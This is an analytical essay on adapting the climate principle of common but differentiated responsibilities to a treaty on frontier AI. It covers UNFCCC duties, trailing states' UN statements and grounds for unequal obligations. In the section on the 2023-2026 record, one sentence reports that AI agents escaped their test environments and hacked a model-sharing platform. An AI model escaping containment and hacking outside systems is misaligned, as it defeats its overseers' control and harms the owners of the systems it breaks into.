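# Common but differentiated responsibilities: the climate principle as a model for unequal AI obligations

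## What common but differentiated responsibilities means

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle in international environmental law that all states share a duty to address a problem but owe different amounts or kinds of effort. Governments adopted it in June 1992 at the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, and they have argued about its meaning in climate negotiations ever since. Some people now propose applying it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the work of building them. Whether that would work depends on what the principle commits anyone to, and it commits them to less than its fame suggests.

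### The two texts of 1992

Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states have a general duty to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem. They have "common but differentiated responsibilities" because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

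The United Nations (1992) opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) for signature at the same conference. Unlike the declaration, the convention is a treaty. Under Article 3.1, its parties should protect the climate system on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Accordingly, developed countries "should take the lead". The convention adds "respective capabilities" to the Rio phrase, which matters because a state's past contribution to a problem and its present ability to address it can imply different responsibilities.

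"Common" means that the duty falls on every state, so even a poor country with tiny emissions owes something. "Differentiated" means that the shares may be unequal. In *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, the international lawyer Lavanya Rajamani (2015) found that the principle gives firm guidance only on these two points. Governments disagreed about its core content, its legal status and how to apply it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, also gave the principle a limited role in an advisory opinion of July 2025. The Court said that it "does not establish new obligations" but guides the interpretation of obligations that states have from other sources.

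A sentence about CBDR in the preamble of an AI agreement would therefore settle almost nothing about each state's duties, because a state that wanted lighter duties would quote "differentiated" and its rival would quote "common". The climate convention allocates the actual duties in Article 4.

### How Article 4 divides the work

Article 4 has layers, and the heavier duties fall on fewer states.

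Article 4.1 gives every party ten duties. These include publishing a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, running a national programme of measures against climate change, cooperating on technology and research, and reporting to the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing meeting. None of the ten sets a numerical emissions target, and even in carrying out these shared duties, each party may take its own development priorities into account. The International Court of Justice nonetheless held that all ten are legally binding. A state breaks the treaty if it publishes no inventory, but on technology cooperation it only has to make its best efforts.

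Article 4.2 adds duties for Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised states. In 1992 the list included 35 countries and the European Economic Community. Each had to adopt policies limiting its emissions and report on them in detail, "with the aim of returning" those emissions to their 1990 levels. This aim is less binding than the duty to adopt policies, which, according to the Court, a state cannot meet by passing a policy as a mere formality.

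Article 4.3 requires the countries in Annex II to provide "new and additional" money to developing countries. Annex II lists the richer members of Annex I, meaning all except the eleven formerly communist countries that were moving to a market economy in 1992. The money must cover the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed full *incremental* cost of the measures they take under Article 4.1. Incremental cost is the extra expense of doing something in a climate-friendly way instead of the ordinary way. Article 4.5 also requires Annex II countries to help with the transfer of technology.

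Everyone else is a non-Annex I party. These states owe what Article 4.1 requires and no emission limits, unless they volunteer for more.

Article 4.7 makes developing countries' duties lighter and, in practice, conditional. How far these countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver the finance and technology they promised. The same paragraph recognises economic development and the end of poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". Reporting deadlines can also depend on funding. Under Article 12.5, a non-Annex I party owes its first report within three years of the convention's entry into force for it, or within three years of the money becoming available. A government still waiting for funds can therefore argue that the three years have not begun.

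Anyone drafting an AI agreement should examine that link between funding and obligations carefully before copying it. When a developing country does less about emissions because the money is late, the world warms somewhat more. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a party could treat its limits on dangerous training as suspended because a grant or a shipment of chips had not arrived. That might be tolerable for a reporting duty, but it is much harder to accept for the limit that the agreement exists to impose.

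### Five things an agreement can vary

"Lighter duties" is a loose expression, and it covers several separate choices. Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, a set of slides for the UN climate talks, sorted them by legal force, central obligations, implementation and assistance. A slightly different list is handier for drafting. An agreement can vary five things, and the climate regime has varied all of them:

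1. The content of duties: the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised states alone.
2. Deadlines: Annex I parties had six months to make their first report, most others had three years, and the least developed countries could choose their own date.
3. Reporting: Annex I parties must estimate what their policies will do to their emissions, while other parties owe an inventory and a general description of their steps.
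4. Finance: Annex II parties pay, and developing countries receive.
5. Consequences of breach: under Kyoto only Annex I parties faced penalties, and other parties could expect advice and help.

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee had two branches, according to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. The enforcement branch judged Annex I parties. If one of them exceeded its target, it had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, and it could not sell emission allowances until the branch restored its right to do so. The facilitative branch could offer any party advice, money or technical assistance, and had to take CBDR into account when it did.

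These choices can be made separately. A draft could set the same limit for every state but cover some states' costs of meeting it, or give some states a later deadline. Kyoto placed the heavier obligations of almost every kind on one group of states, and Rajamani described its use of targets for developed countries alone as unique among environmental treaties. According to *Climate, Trade, and Equity* (2026), a discussion paper from the American climate policy centre C2ES, the Paris Agreement of 2015 keeps the distinction between developed and developing countries but does not refer to the annexes, and lets each state define its own pledge.

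Being able to separate the forms of differentiation matters more for AI than it did for climate, because only some of them affect the danger. A state can get help paying its inspectors and still face the same limit as everyone else, but a higher limit would let it build what other states may not.

A sixth way to differentiate is to write one duty for all parties and soften it with a qualifier. Every party to the climate convention must submit an emissions inventory "to the extent its capacities permit". Rajamani calls this implicit differentiation. Drafters like it because nobody has to argue over a list of countries. Its weakness is that each government judges its own capacities, and a duty to secure dangerous AI models "to the extent feasible" would have the same problem.

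### Leading states, trailing states and the containment charge

The 1992 annexes group countries by wealth and industrial history. For AI, distance from the frontier is a more useful measure. A *leading state* is one whose developers build the most capable AI models, and the United States is the obvious case. A *trailing state* is one whose developers are behind the leaders, whether by months or by decades. Trailing states include countries with large AI industries and countries with none, so the category needs a subdivision. A *frontier-capable trailing state* is close enough behind to reach dangerous capabilities soon if nothing restrains it. China is the main example. The boundary of this subgroup is a matter of judgement, and it will move as the cost of building a given level of capability falls.

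The *containment charge* is the claim that limits on frontier AI are meant to keep trailing states behind, or would have that effect. Intent and effect are separate issues, because a limit could hold trailing states back even if everyone who wrote it was sincere. No treaty text can prove that its drafters had good intentions, but they can do a good deal about its effects.

Developing countries had a similar suspicion about environmental rules in 1992, and that year's texts addressed it. Principle 3 of the Rio Declaration affirms a right to development. Principle 11 states that some countries' standards may be "inappropriate and of unwarranted economic and social cost" to others. Article 3.5 of the climate convention says that climate measures should not amount to "a disguised restriction on international trade". The largest part of the response was CBDR, under which rich countries would act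 first and provide funding.

That was a reasonable bargain given the facts of 1992. The preamble to the convention records that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per head in developing countries were still low. Warming also depends on total emissions, so a state with a light duty adds only its own share. The parties knew that developing countries' shares would grow, as the preamble also records, but the growth would take decades and they could expect to renegotiate during that time.

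Much of this reasoning also applies to states that are decades behind the frontier. A limit on training the most capable models does not restrict what they can do today, and exempting them adds little danger, at least as long as developers from elsewhere don't move there to use the exemption.

It does not carry over to a frontier-capable trailing state. Such a state can claim a lighter duty on familiar climate grounds: it started later, it did less to create the hazard, and its people may be poorer. It can also create the danger by itself. If the worst risks come from the abilities of a single system, then one developer in one country is enough, and it is no comfort that the rest of the world has kept to its limits. (Someone who worries mainly about harms that build up gradually, such as lost jobs, will find the climate comparison less strained.)

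The climate regime also has states that fall between the developed and developing categories. The International Court of Justice described countries that have "progressed considerably in their development" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act, and it held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". That group took decades to emerge after the convention was signed, whereas an AI agreement would, from the start, include the party that is hardest to classify.

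If that party gets a lighter limit, the agreement fails to restrain one of the few programmes capable of producing the danger, and the leading state has little reason to accept a limit that its closest rival escapes. Rajamani warned more generally in a 2015 brief that although treaties differentiate partly to attract more members, favouring some states can put off others. If the party gets an identical limit, however, it may see itself as frozen in second place, which would be strong evidence for the containment charge.

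In the 2013 slides, Rajamani proposed that differentiation should stop when it begins to detract from the treaty's object and purpose, or when the relevant differences between the parties have gone. Applied to the training of dangerous models, both limits seem to favour equal treatment for leading and frontier-capable trailing states. But Rajamani also called identifying relevant differences "a value-laden and subjective exercise", and Washington and Beijing would certainly disagree about them. Whether the climate model transfers therefore depends on the frontier-capable trailing states. Some difference in dates, money, reporting or benefits would have to be valuable enough to persuade them to join while leaving the central limit on training intact.

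A drafter who wants to differentiate states' obligations has to start with the complaint, since a concession that answers the wrong grievance achieves nothing. The next step is to choose the ground for treating states unequally, which could be past contribution, capability or need. That ground helps to show which duties must be common to all parties. The drafter can then choose how to sort states for the remaining duties, whether by a fixed list, by pledges that states set for themselves, or by thresholds and grace periods. Funding comes after sorting, because the sorting determines who pays and who receives. Each of these choices opens loopholes, which the drafter has to find before the parties do. Finally, the drafter has to consider whether the states that matter would sign.

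## Establishing what trailing states object to

Since 2023 the governments of trailing states have described their objections to AI restraint in some detail, mostly at the United Nations. Few have rejected limits on frontier AI outright. Their complaints concern who writes the rules, who can get chips and models, whether the rules would lock in today's ranking, and who pays. Lighter duties would ease the concerns about lock-in and cost, but not those about rule-making and access.

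Diplomatic statements don't reveal a government's motives, but a drafter can work without knowing them. A government that has publicly asked for something will find it harder to refuse a text that provides it.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, has more than 130 members and usually speaks jointly with China. In May 2023, during talks on a UN digital agreement, the Group of 77 (2023) asked for preferential access to advanced technologies and for "ending discriminatory restrictions". The Group of 77 (2026) was more specific in New York on 8 May 2026, when it said that measures restricting technology flows risked widening the gap in AI capabilities and "must be carefully examined". It also objected to high costs, to the concentration of data and computing power in a few countries and companies, and to any process that left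 out most of the world's population. But it called voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks and asked for adequate safeguards, which suggests that it does not oppose regulation.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 (2026), which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group endorsed transparency, accountability and human oversight, but said such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could implement them. It wanted finance, technology transfer and respect for each state's "national circumstances, development priorities and policy space".

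Governments had shown the same preference in the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first. (Capacity-building is UN language for helping countries acquire infrastructure, skills and institutions.) Most other groups ranked safety first. The finding doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government that ranks safety second may still want it. But governments sign treaties, and a draft that offers limits now and help later reverses their ranking.

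AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to the Council to ask for international safeguards.

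Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came close to defining the containment charge in his response. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar worried that a small group would control the speed of frontier work while restrictions kept everyone else behind. If that happened, inequalities between countries would deepen, and policies adopted for safety could end up as "technological exclusion". Dar was objecting to these possible effects, and he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously. He also said that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities.

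Other governments put the emphasis elsewhere, as Jahangir and Hendrix show in their collection of statements from that week:

- Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."
- The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", and backed a proposed capacity-building fund.
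- India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models.
- Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

Türkiye, on the other hand, wanted a UN convention on AI and wanted it faster. These short extracts from long speeches are better evidence of what each government chose to stress than of what it would accept in a negotiation.

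### China's initiatives and the American refusal

China makes many of the same complaints from a very different position. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese officials have cited it ever since, as in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, an article for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, Lean (2026) sums up Beijing's vision as global collaboration to deliver equal rights and opportunities for all countries. This demand for equality is not obviously a demand for CBDR, because a state that insists on equal rights may dislike a treaty that puts it in a lower tier, even one with easier obligations.

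China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at the September 2026 meeting Fu warned of major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and of blocs that force other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models.

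China is also building an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai. Pakistan is a founding member. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. On that description, its appeal is membership and access. A government that feels shut out of Western-led forums can be a member of this one from the start without accepting a limit on training.

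The United States told the Security Council that it wanted no new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Kratsios added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation mentions an exception, a narrow deal between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents. Washington also offers to share the technology's benefits with "our allies and partners". In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. A trailing state outside that group may see the offer as a choice between sides, which is how Fu described such groupings.

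In September 2026 the leading state was not asking anyone to accept a limit. Company executives were pressing for common standards, as were Finland, Norway and France, which chaired the Council meeting. Finland and Norway called for testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and 22 leaders supported that call at its launch. Dar's warning about pacing was about a rule that did not yet exist. The complaints about access, cost and voice are about conditions that trailing states already face, and they would persist even if every proposal for a limit failed.

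### Exclusion from rule-making

Exclusion from rule-making may be the most widely shared complaint. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Barbados wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa asked for an African stake in writing them. The Express Tribune's *AI must not deepen inequality* (2026) reports that Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said in November that most countries of the Global South had remained outside the major AI governance initiatives.

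The numbers support Khawaja, at least for the earlier initiatives. A total of 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives launched between 2019 and May 2024, from the OECD's AI principles to the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit. All but one belonged to the UN's African, Asia-Pacific or Latin American and Caribbean groups.

Lighter duties do not meet this complaint, because the states making it want a seat and a vote. A treaty could excuse a state from every obligation and still give it no say, and its government might reasonably take the exemption as a sign that nobody thought the state mattered. The climate convention is a useful precedent because every party sits in the Conference of the Parties, whatever duties its annex status gives it. An AI agreement could likewise give every party a seat without loosening any limit.

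Dar asked for universal participation under the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, went further and said that states should decide on controls nationally and that dialogue must rest on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). If 193 governments had to agree on every change to a technical threshold, the process would be so slow that the threshold would be out of date most of the time. All parties could instead adopt the limit and the method for revising it, then leave the revisions to a smaller body that trailing states help to elect. Trailing states would not have a veto, but they would have much more influence than they have now.

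### Denial of chips and models

The Group of 77 complains of restrictions on technology flows, and Bangladesh asks for affordable access. Both are describing things they cannot get. Khawaja asked for open-source models and equitable access to AI infrastructure. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, relayed by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else.

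Suppose a treaty forbids American developers to train a model above a certain size without inspection, and exempts Bangladesh. A developer in Dhaka now has a legal right to train a model of any size, and exactly as many chips as before. What stops that developer is an export licence, a price or an unreliable power supply, and the exemption changes none of them. **Lighter duties alone do nothing about denied access.**

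Relief for trailing states has to come from a duty on others, such as requiring leading states to sell, share or pay. The climate precedent is the technology-transfer duty in Article 4.5, not the lighter treatment of non-Annex I parties. Differentiation can still provide this relief, but only by raising the obligations of the states that hold the technology.

A carelessly drafted agreement could make the denial of chips to trailing states worse. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would probably need to know where large stocks of chips are, and the obvious way to punish a state that stays outside the agreement or cheats is to cut off its supply. A government that already suspects that export controls serve commercial ends would see them written into a treaty. The agreement would need to specify which chip sales the parties must allow as well as which they must block.

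Access also needs a limit, because an agreement cannot both restrict the most dangerous models and promise copies of them to every party. This conflict is less serious for states far behind, since most of the uses that the Group of 77 listed in Geneva (public services, schools, health systems, farming and climate resilience) do not need a frontier model. China's complaint about barriers is harder to satisfy, because the chips it would need to reach the frontier are the main target of a limit on training.

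### A ranking frozen by the rules

Dar's remark about gatekeeping belongs here, and so does India's claim to a right to build its own models. The fear is that a limit would arrive just after the leaders had got what they wanted, and would stop everyone else on the way up. (Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to pre-emptive regulation of AI by any government. That is a different quarrel, and no degree of differentiation would settle it.)

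Lighter duties address this complaint directly, because a state with a higher limit or a later starting date can keep advancing while the leaders wait. But giving that extra room to a trailing state capable of frontier development would defeat the agreement.

Whether an identical rule for all states would actually preserve the current ranking depends on what the rule limits, so a drafter should check this before conceding that room. For example, one state might train its largest models with 100 units of computation and another with 10.

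- Under a common ceiling of 100, the follower can catch up.
- Under a rule that lets each state grow by 50 per cent a year, it cannot. After three years the leader has about 338 units and the follower about 34. The ratio is still ten to one, and the gap has grown from 90 units to 304.
- Under a halt that stops each state at its present level, the follower keeps its 10 units for as long as the halt lasts.

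All three rules use the same wording for both states, but only the last two justify the complaint. Dar used the word "pacing", which could describe any of the three, so a government that hears it has good reason to ask which rule the speaker means.

A common ceiling therefore answers much, but not all, of the objection without allowing anyone to go higher. The leader keeps the models it has already trained and the experience of training them. The follower can reach the ceiling only if it can get the chips, so a promise of equal ceilings means little from a state that blocks chip sales.

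States that are decades behind are unlikely to reach any such ceiling soon. According to The Express Tribune, Pakistan's plans include $1 billion for AI, training for a million young people and an 8.5-megawatt data centre. A limit set at the frontier would be unlikely to interfere with any of that. Such a state can fairly want an assurance that the limit will not be gradually lowered until it interferes with these plans. A fixed rule about who may lower the limit would provide more assurance than an exemption the state has no means of using.

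### Costs that poor states cannot bear

The statements combine the cost of complying with rules, such as paying for inspectors, laboratories and reports, with the cost of having any AI to regulate. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, mentioned both in its statement to the Geneva dialogue. It listed gaps in connectivity, energy, computing and finance, and in the institutions needed "to test, evaluate and verify AI systems". The centre added that access without the capability to use it does not amount to inclusion.

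Lighter duties reduce compliance costs. A state with no frontier developers does not need a laboratory to evaluate frontier models, and it loses nothing by reporting every four years instead of every year. But lighter duties do not reduce the cost of data centres and power lines, which a state would face with or without the treaty.

An exemption may be the wrong remedy even for compliance. Suppose a poor country hosts a large data centre for a foreign company and cannot afford to check its security. Excusing the country from the check would save it money but leave the models in the building easier to steal. If other parties paid for the check, the protection would stay in place. The Group of 77 asked in Geneva for this kind of support, so that all countries could implement the principles. The amount, source and terms of the money are a matter for the finance provisions.

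### Who has asked for CBDR by name

Two coalitions of civil-society organisations have asked by name for the principle to be applied to AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognise CBDR as "a ground norm for international AI governance" in its written submission of 7 May 2026, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). On 3 July it repeated the demand with the Global South Alliance in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which includes applying CBDR to international AI cooperation among five commitments they urged on the Geneva meeting. The forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations and the alliance is a network of 26, according to CADE's summary of the statement, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

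The two coalitions used CBDR mainly to mean support for developing countries. They argued that an unequal world economy undermines digital infrastructure and skills in these countries, and that correcting this requires global commitments to support "regenerative, locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South", as Lean quotes them. They also proposed a shared public computing facility for researchers from these countries, called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory.

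The coalitions did not ask for lighter safety duties. In its May submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum rejected voluntary safety commitments and called for a precautionary approach, with mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are used and audits afterwards. In July, the coalitions added a call for a global moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as AI-driven autonomous weapons. Their version of the principle is closer to Annex II's duty to pay than to Kyoto's exemption from targets. A drafter could accept much of it without changing the limit on dangerous training.

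The coalitions complained that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate global AI systems. If dominance is the reason for giving some states greater obligations, China would probably be one of those states, and it might not welcome that.

No government appears to have used the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" for AI in the statements considered here. The Group of 77 did not use it in May 2023, May 2026 or July 2026, and neither did the governments that the press quoted from the September meetings. The South Centre spoke of "differentiated" impacts, but it meant the harm that AI does to developing countries, not the duties they should owe. UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with climate change in September and, Dunya News reports, drew the lesson that developing nations should have an equal voice. In November he asked for "common baselines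 for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Given how many governments spoke, one may well have used the phrase elsewhere.

In May the Group of 77 came close to invoking CBDR without naming it, saying that AI governance frameworks should be "responsive to different national contexts and capacities", which is the language of implicit differentiation. The group's members know the phrase, having relied on CBDR in climate talks for more than thirty years. One plausible reason they left it out is that nobody had yet presented them with binding duties on frontier AI, so they had no obligations to negotiate down. If that is right, they will start using the phrase soon after the first serious draft of such duties appears.

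Supporters of that draft also disagree about why duties should be unequal. The Global Digital Justice Forum justified CBDR as redress for "extractivism", meaning AI companies taking labour, minerals, energy and water from the South at its expense. The Group of 77 based its case mostly on what its members lack.

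## Choosing the ground for unequal duties: past contribution, capability or need

Climate negotiators have justified unequal duties on grounds of past contribution, capability and need. A state owes more if it did more to cause the problem (past contribution) or has more means to act (capability). It owes less if its people have more urgent uses for its resources (need). The Global Digital Justice Forum's argument from redress corresponds to past contribution, and the Group of 77's argument from lack corresponds to need.

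The choice of ground changes who owes what. A country with large past emissions and a ruined economy owes a great deal if duties follow contribution, and little if they follow capability. The reverse is true for a country that has only recently become rich. The choice also affects how duties change over time, since a state's capability can change within a few years, while its past emissions are fixed.

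### Past contribution: Brazil's formula and the American refusal

Brazil made the most precise attempt to base duties on past contribution. In May 1997, during the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, it proposed dividing emission cuts among the industrialised countries according to how much warming each had caused. The proposal appears in the UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), a compilation of governments' proposals.

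Some governments preferred a flat rate, under which every industrialised country would cut its emissions by the same percentage. Brazil objected that a flat rate penalised countries that had kept their emissions low before the baseline year. Its alternative had three steps:

1. Use a simple climate model to convert each country's emissions into a rise in global temperature, including the effect of gases it had already put into the air.
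2. Set a total cut for the group. Brazil suggested holding annual emissions at their 1990 level until 2000, then lowering them to 30 per cent below that level by 2020.
3. Give each country a share of the cut equal to its share of the group's warming.

The group's cut would be divided among its countries in proportion to the warming each had caused. A country that had caused a fifth of the group's warming would make a fifth of the cut.

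Judging responsibility by warming caused gives a different result from judging it by annual emissions, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Brazil estimated that 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020. Under a standard scenario of the time, developing countries' annual emissions would equal those of industrialised countries in 2037, but the warming each group had caused would not be equal until 2162, 125 years later.

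Brazil proposed that industrialised countries that exceeded their emissions ceilings would pay into a fund. It proposed no cuts for developing countries, which would draw on the fund in proportion to their own contribution to warming, so the largest emitters among them would receive the most.

China endorsed the proposal and said it showed the "real" relative responsibility of the two groups, according to Down To Earth's *A Brazilian Proposal*. But a later evaluation, summarised in edie's *climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to c02 increases*, found that the original calculations contained scientific errors and overstated the industrialised countries' share of warming. The Kyoto conference sent the formula to the convention's scientific advisers. UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions by the Chairman* (1998) recorded that the Kyoto Protocol's clean development mechanism,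 which lets industrialised countries earn credits from projects in developing ones, had overtaken the proposed fund.

The United States had rejected the premise five years earlier. At Rio in 1992 every other government agreed not to reopen the text of the declaration, so the American delegation filed its reservations in writing. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied that the United States accepted international obligations or liabilities, or that developing countries' responsibilities were reduced. If a state must act because it caused the damage, it may also face claims for compensation from the victims.

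The same caution shaped the climate convention. Rajamani (2026) recounts in *Untangling the Gordian knot* that American negotiators proposed amendments to keep Article 3 as guidance and to stop the principle from spreading beyond the convention. Article 3 does not mention past contributions, and the drafters deliberately avoided connecting the preamble's remark about developed countries' emissions to responsibility. The words "historical responsibility" occur only once in all the decisions taken under the climate treaties, in the preamble to the 2010 Cancun Agreements. The Mexican chair wrote that text and presented it in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

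The United States has kept to this position under presidents of both parties. In *Reservation by the United States to guiding principle p)*, a record from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, the American delegate repeated the country's 2013 and 2016 objection to applying CBDR to market-based measures for aviation emissions. A drafter who bases an AI agreement on historical responsibility should expect the leading state to enter a similar reservation or refuse to sign.

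### Capability, need and the development threshold

Capability is much less controversial. Rajamani found that everyone accepts the ability to act as at least part of the reason for treating states differently. The words "respective capabilities" in Article 3.1 imply no fault, so a rich government can agree to do more without admitting anything about its past. They also allow duties to change, because a developing country that becomes rich can do more, which makes its old exemption harder to defend.

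Assigning duties by need starts with identifying the people who should not have to bear the burden, and the climate convention's language on poverty reflects this approach. The United States was wary of this ground too, and in its Rio statement it opposed the right to development in Principle 3.

Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict turned need into a formula in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which they first presented in 2004. They set a *development threshold*, a level of income below which nobody has to share the cost of dealing with climate change. In their standard case it was about $20 per person per day, or $7,500 a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. The rest of the calculation combines need with the other two grounds:

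- A country's *capacity* is the total income of its people above the threshold.
- Its *responsibility* is its emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the threshold.
- Its share of the global effort is the average of its share of world capacity and its share of world responsibility.

Suppose the world has two countries with 100 people each. In the rich country everyone earns $22,500, which is $15,000 above the threshold, so its capacity is $1.5 million. In the poor country 80 people earn $2,500, which is below the threshold and adds nothing to its capacity. The other 20 earn $32,500, which is $25,000 above the threshold, so its capacity is $500,000. The rich country has 75 per cent of world capacity and the poor country 25 per cent. If their shares of responsibility are 85 and 15 per cent, averaging each country's two shares gives 80 and 20 per cent. If the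 world needs to cut 1,000 tonnes, the rich country owes 800 and the poor country 200.

Average income in the poor country is $8,500, only $1,000 above the threshold. Using that average would have put the country's share of world capacity at about 6 per cent instead of 25, because the low incomes of the majority would have offset the high incomes of the minority. The framework uses individual incomes to avoid this.

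With real data for 2010, the standard case assigned 32 per cent of the global effort to the United States, 25 per cent to the European Union, 7.4 per cent to Japan, 6.6 per cent to China and 0.8 per cent to India. Its designers expected governments to negotiate over the thresholds and starting dates, and other choices would produce different shares.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

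The International Court of Justice first examined these grounds for unequal climate duties in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It held that states should share the burdens equitably, taking into account "historical and current contributions" to emissions, present capabilities and national circumstances, including economic and social development. This list covers all three grounds in some form, and the Court did not present it as complete.

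Rajamani, who acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case, considers the reference to history the important advance. In her view, it settles a dispute that governments had avoided for three decades, even though she finds no compelling evidence in the treaty texts that they had agreed to base differentiation on past emissions. The Court was more hesitant about customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It relied on capability to explain how much care a state must take to prevent environmental harm, and did not discuss past emissions. It also did not say whether being especially vulnerable to climate change is a ground for different treatment.

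A state's duties can change as its status changes. The International Court of Justice held that the care a state must take increases as its economy and capacity grow. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption" from the duty of care. Judges Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland added that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". Drafters of AI obligations could adopt the rule against general exemptions almost unchanged.

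Xue Hanqin, the Court's Chinese judge, objected to the group of states that the majority placed between the most and the least developed. By her count, it contains 110 developing countries. Without "specific and credible criteria", she saw no basis for the group in the treaties. Rajamani agrees that the criteria are missing, but points out that the climate treaties have none for any other group either. Governments largely chose for themselves whether to go on the 1992 lists.

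The more serious complaint is that the Court gave no quantities. In *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Matthias Petel argues that the Court affirmed unequal duties but left open who does how much and who pays. It could have discussed how to divide the remaining carbon budget, the emissions still compatible with the agreed temperature goal. The Court chose neither equal shares per person nor *grandfathering*, which gives larger shares to countries that already emit more, although the two methods lead to very different results.

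Petel's description is fair, but it is less clear that a court giving a general opinion should have picked a formula when governments had failed to agree on one since 1992. The opinion also applies the principle to environmental law, so it creates no differentiated duties for AI. It gives a drafter a list of acceptable grounds and a firm statement that status can change, but leaves the drafter to decide how much weight each ground should have.

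### Whether past training creates a historical responsibility

Brazil's paper contains a useful test of whether past emissions should count, based on how long the pollutant lasts. Brazil accepted that current emissions are a valid measure of responsibility for city smog or a polluted river, because the pollutant does not last long and the damage depends on how much is present. Past emissions matter for climate change because most of the carbon dioxide remains.

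A model trained in 2022 does not add to the risk from a model trained in 2027 in the way that old carbon dioxide emissions add to the warming from new ones. If its developer deletes every copy, its direct contribution to the risk ends. Models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a partial exception. Copies stay in circulation, and the developer has almost no ability to limit misuse, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). But that would be a reason to put duties on developers who release weights, and they may not be in the leading state.

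AI's rapid growth weakens the comparison further. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If use had grown at that rate for long enough, the latest year would account for about 70 per cent of all AI computation ever done, and the latest two years for about 91 per cent. Greenhouse gas emissions are spread over a much longer period. About 58 per cent of what people emitted between the start of industrialisation and 2019 dates from before 1990, according to figures that the International Court of Justice cited.

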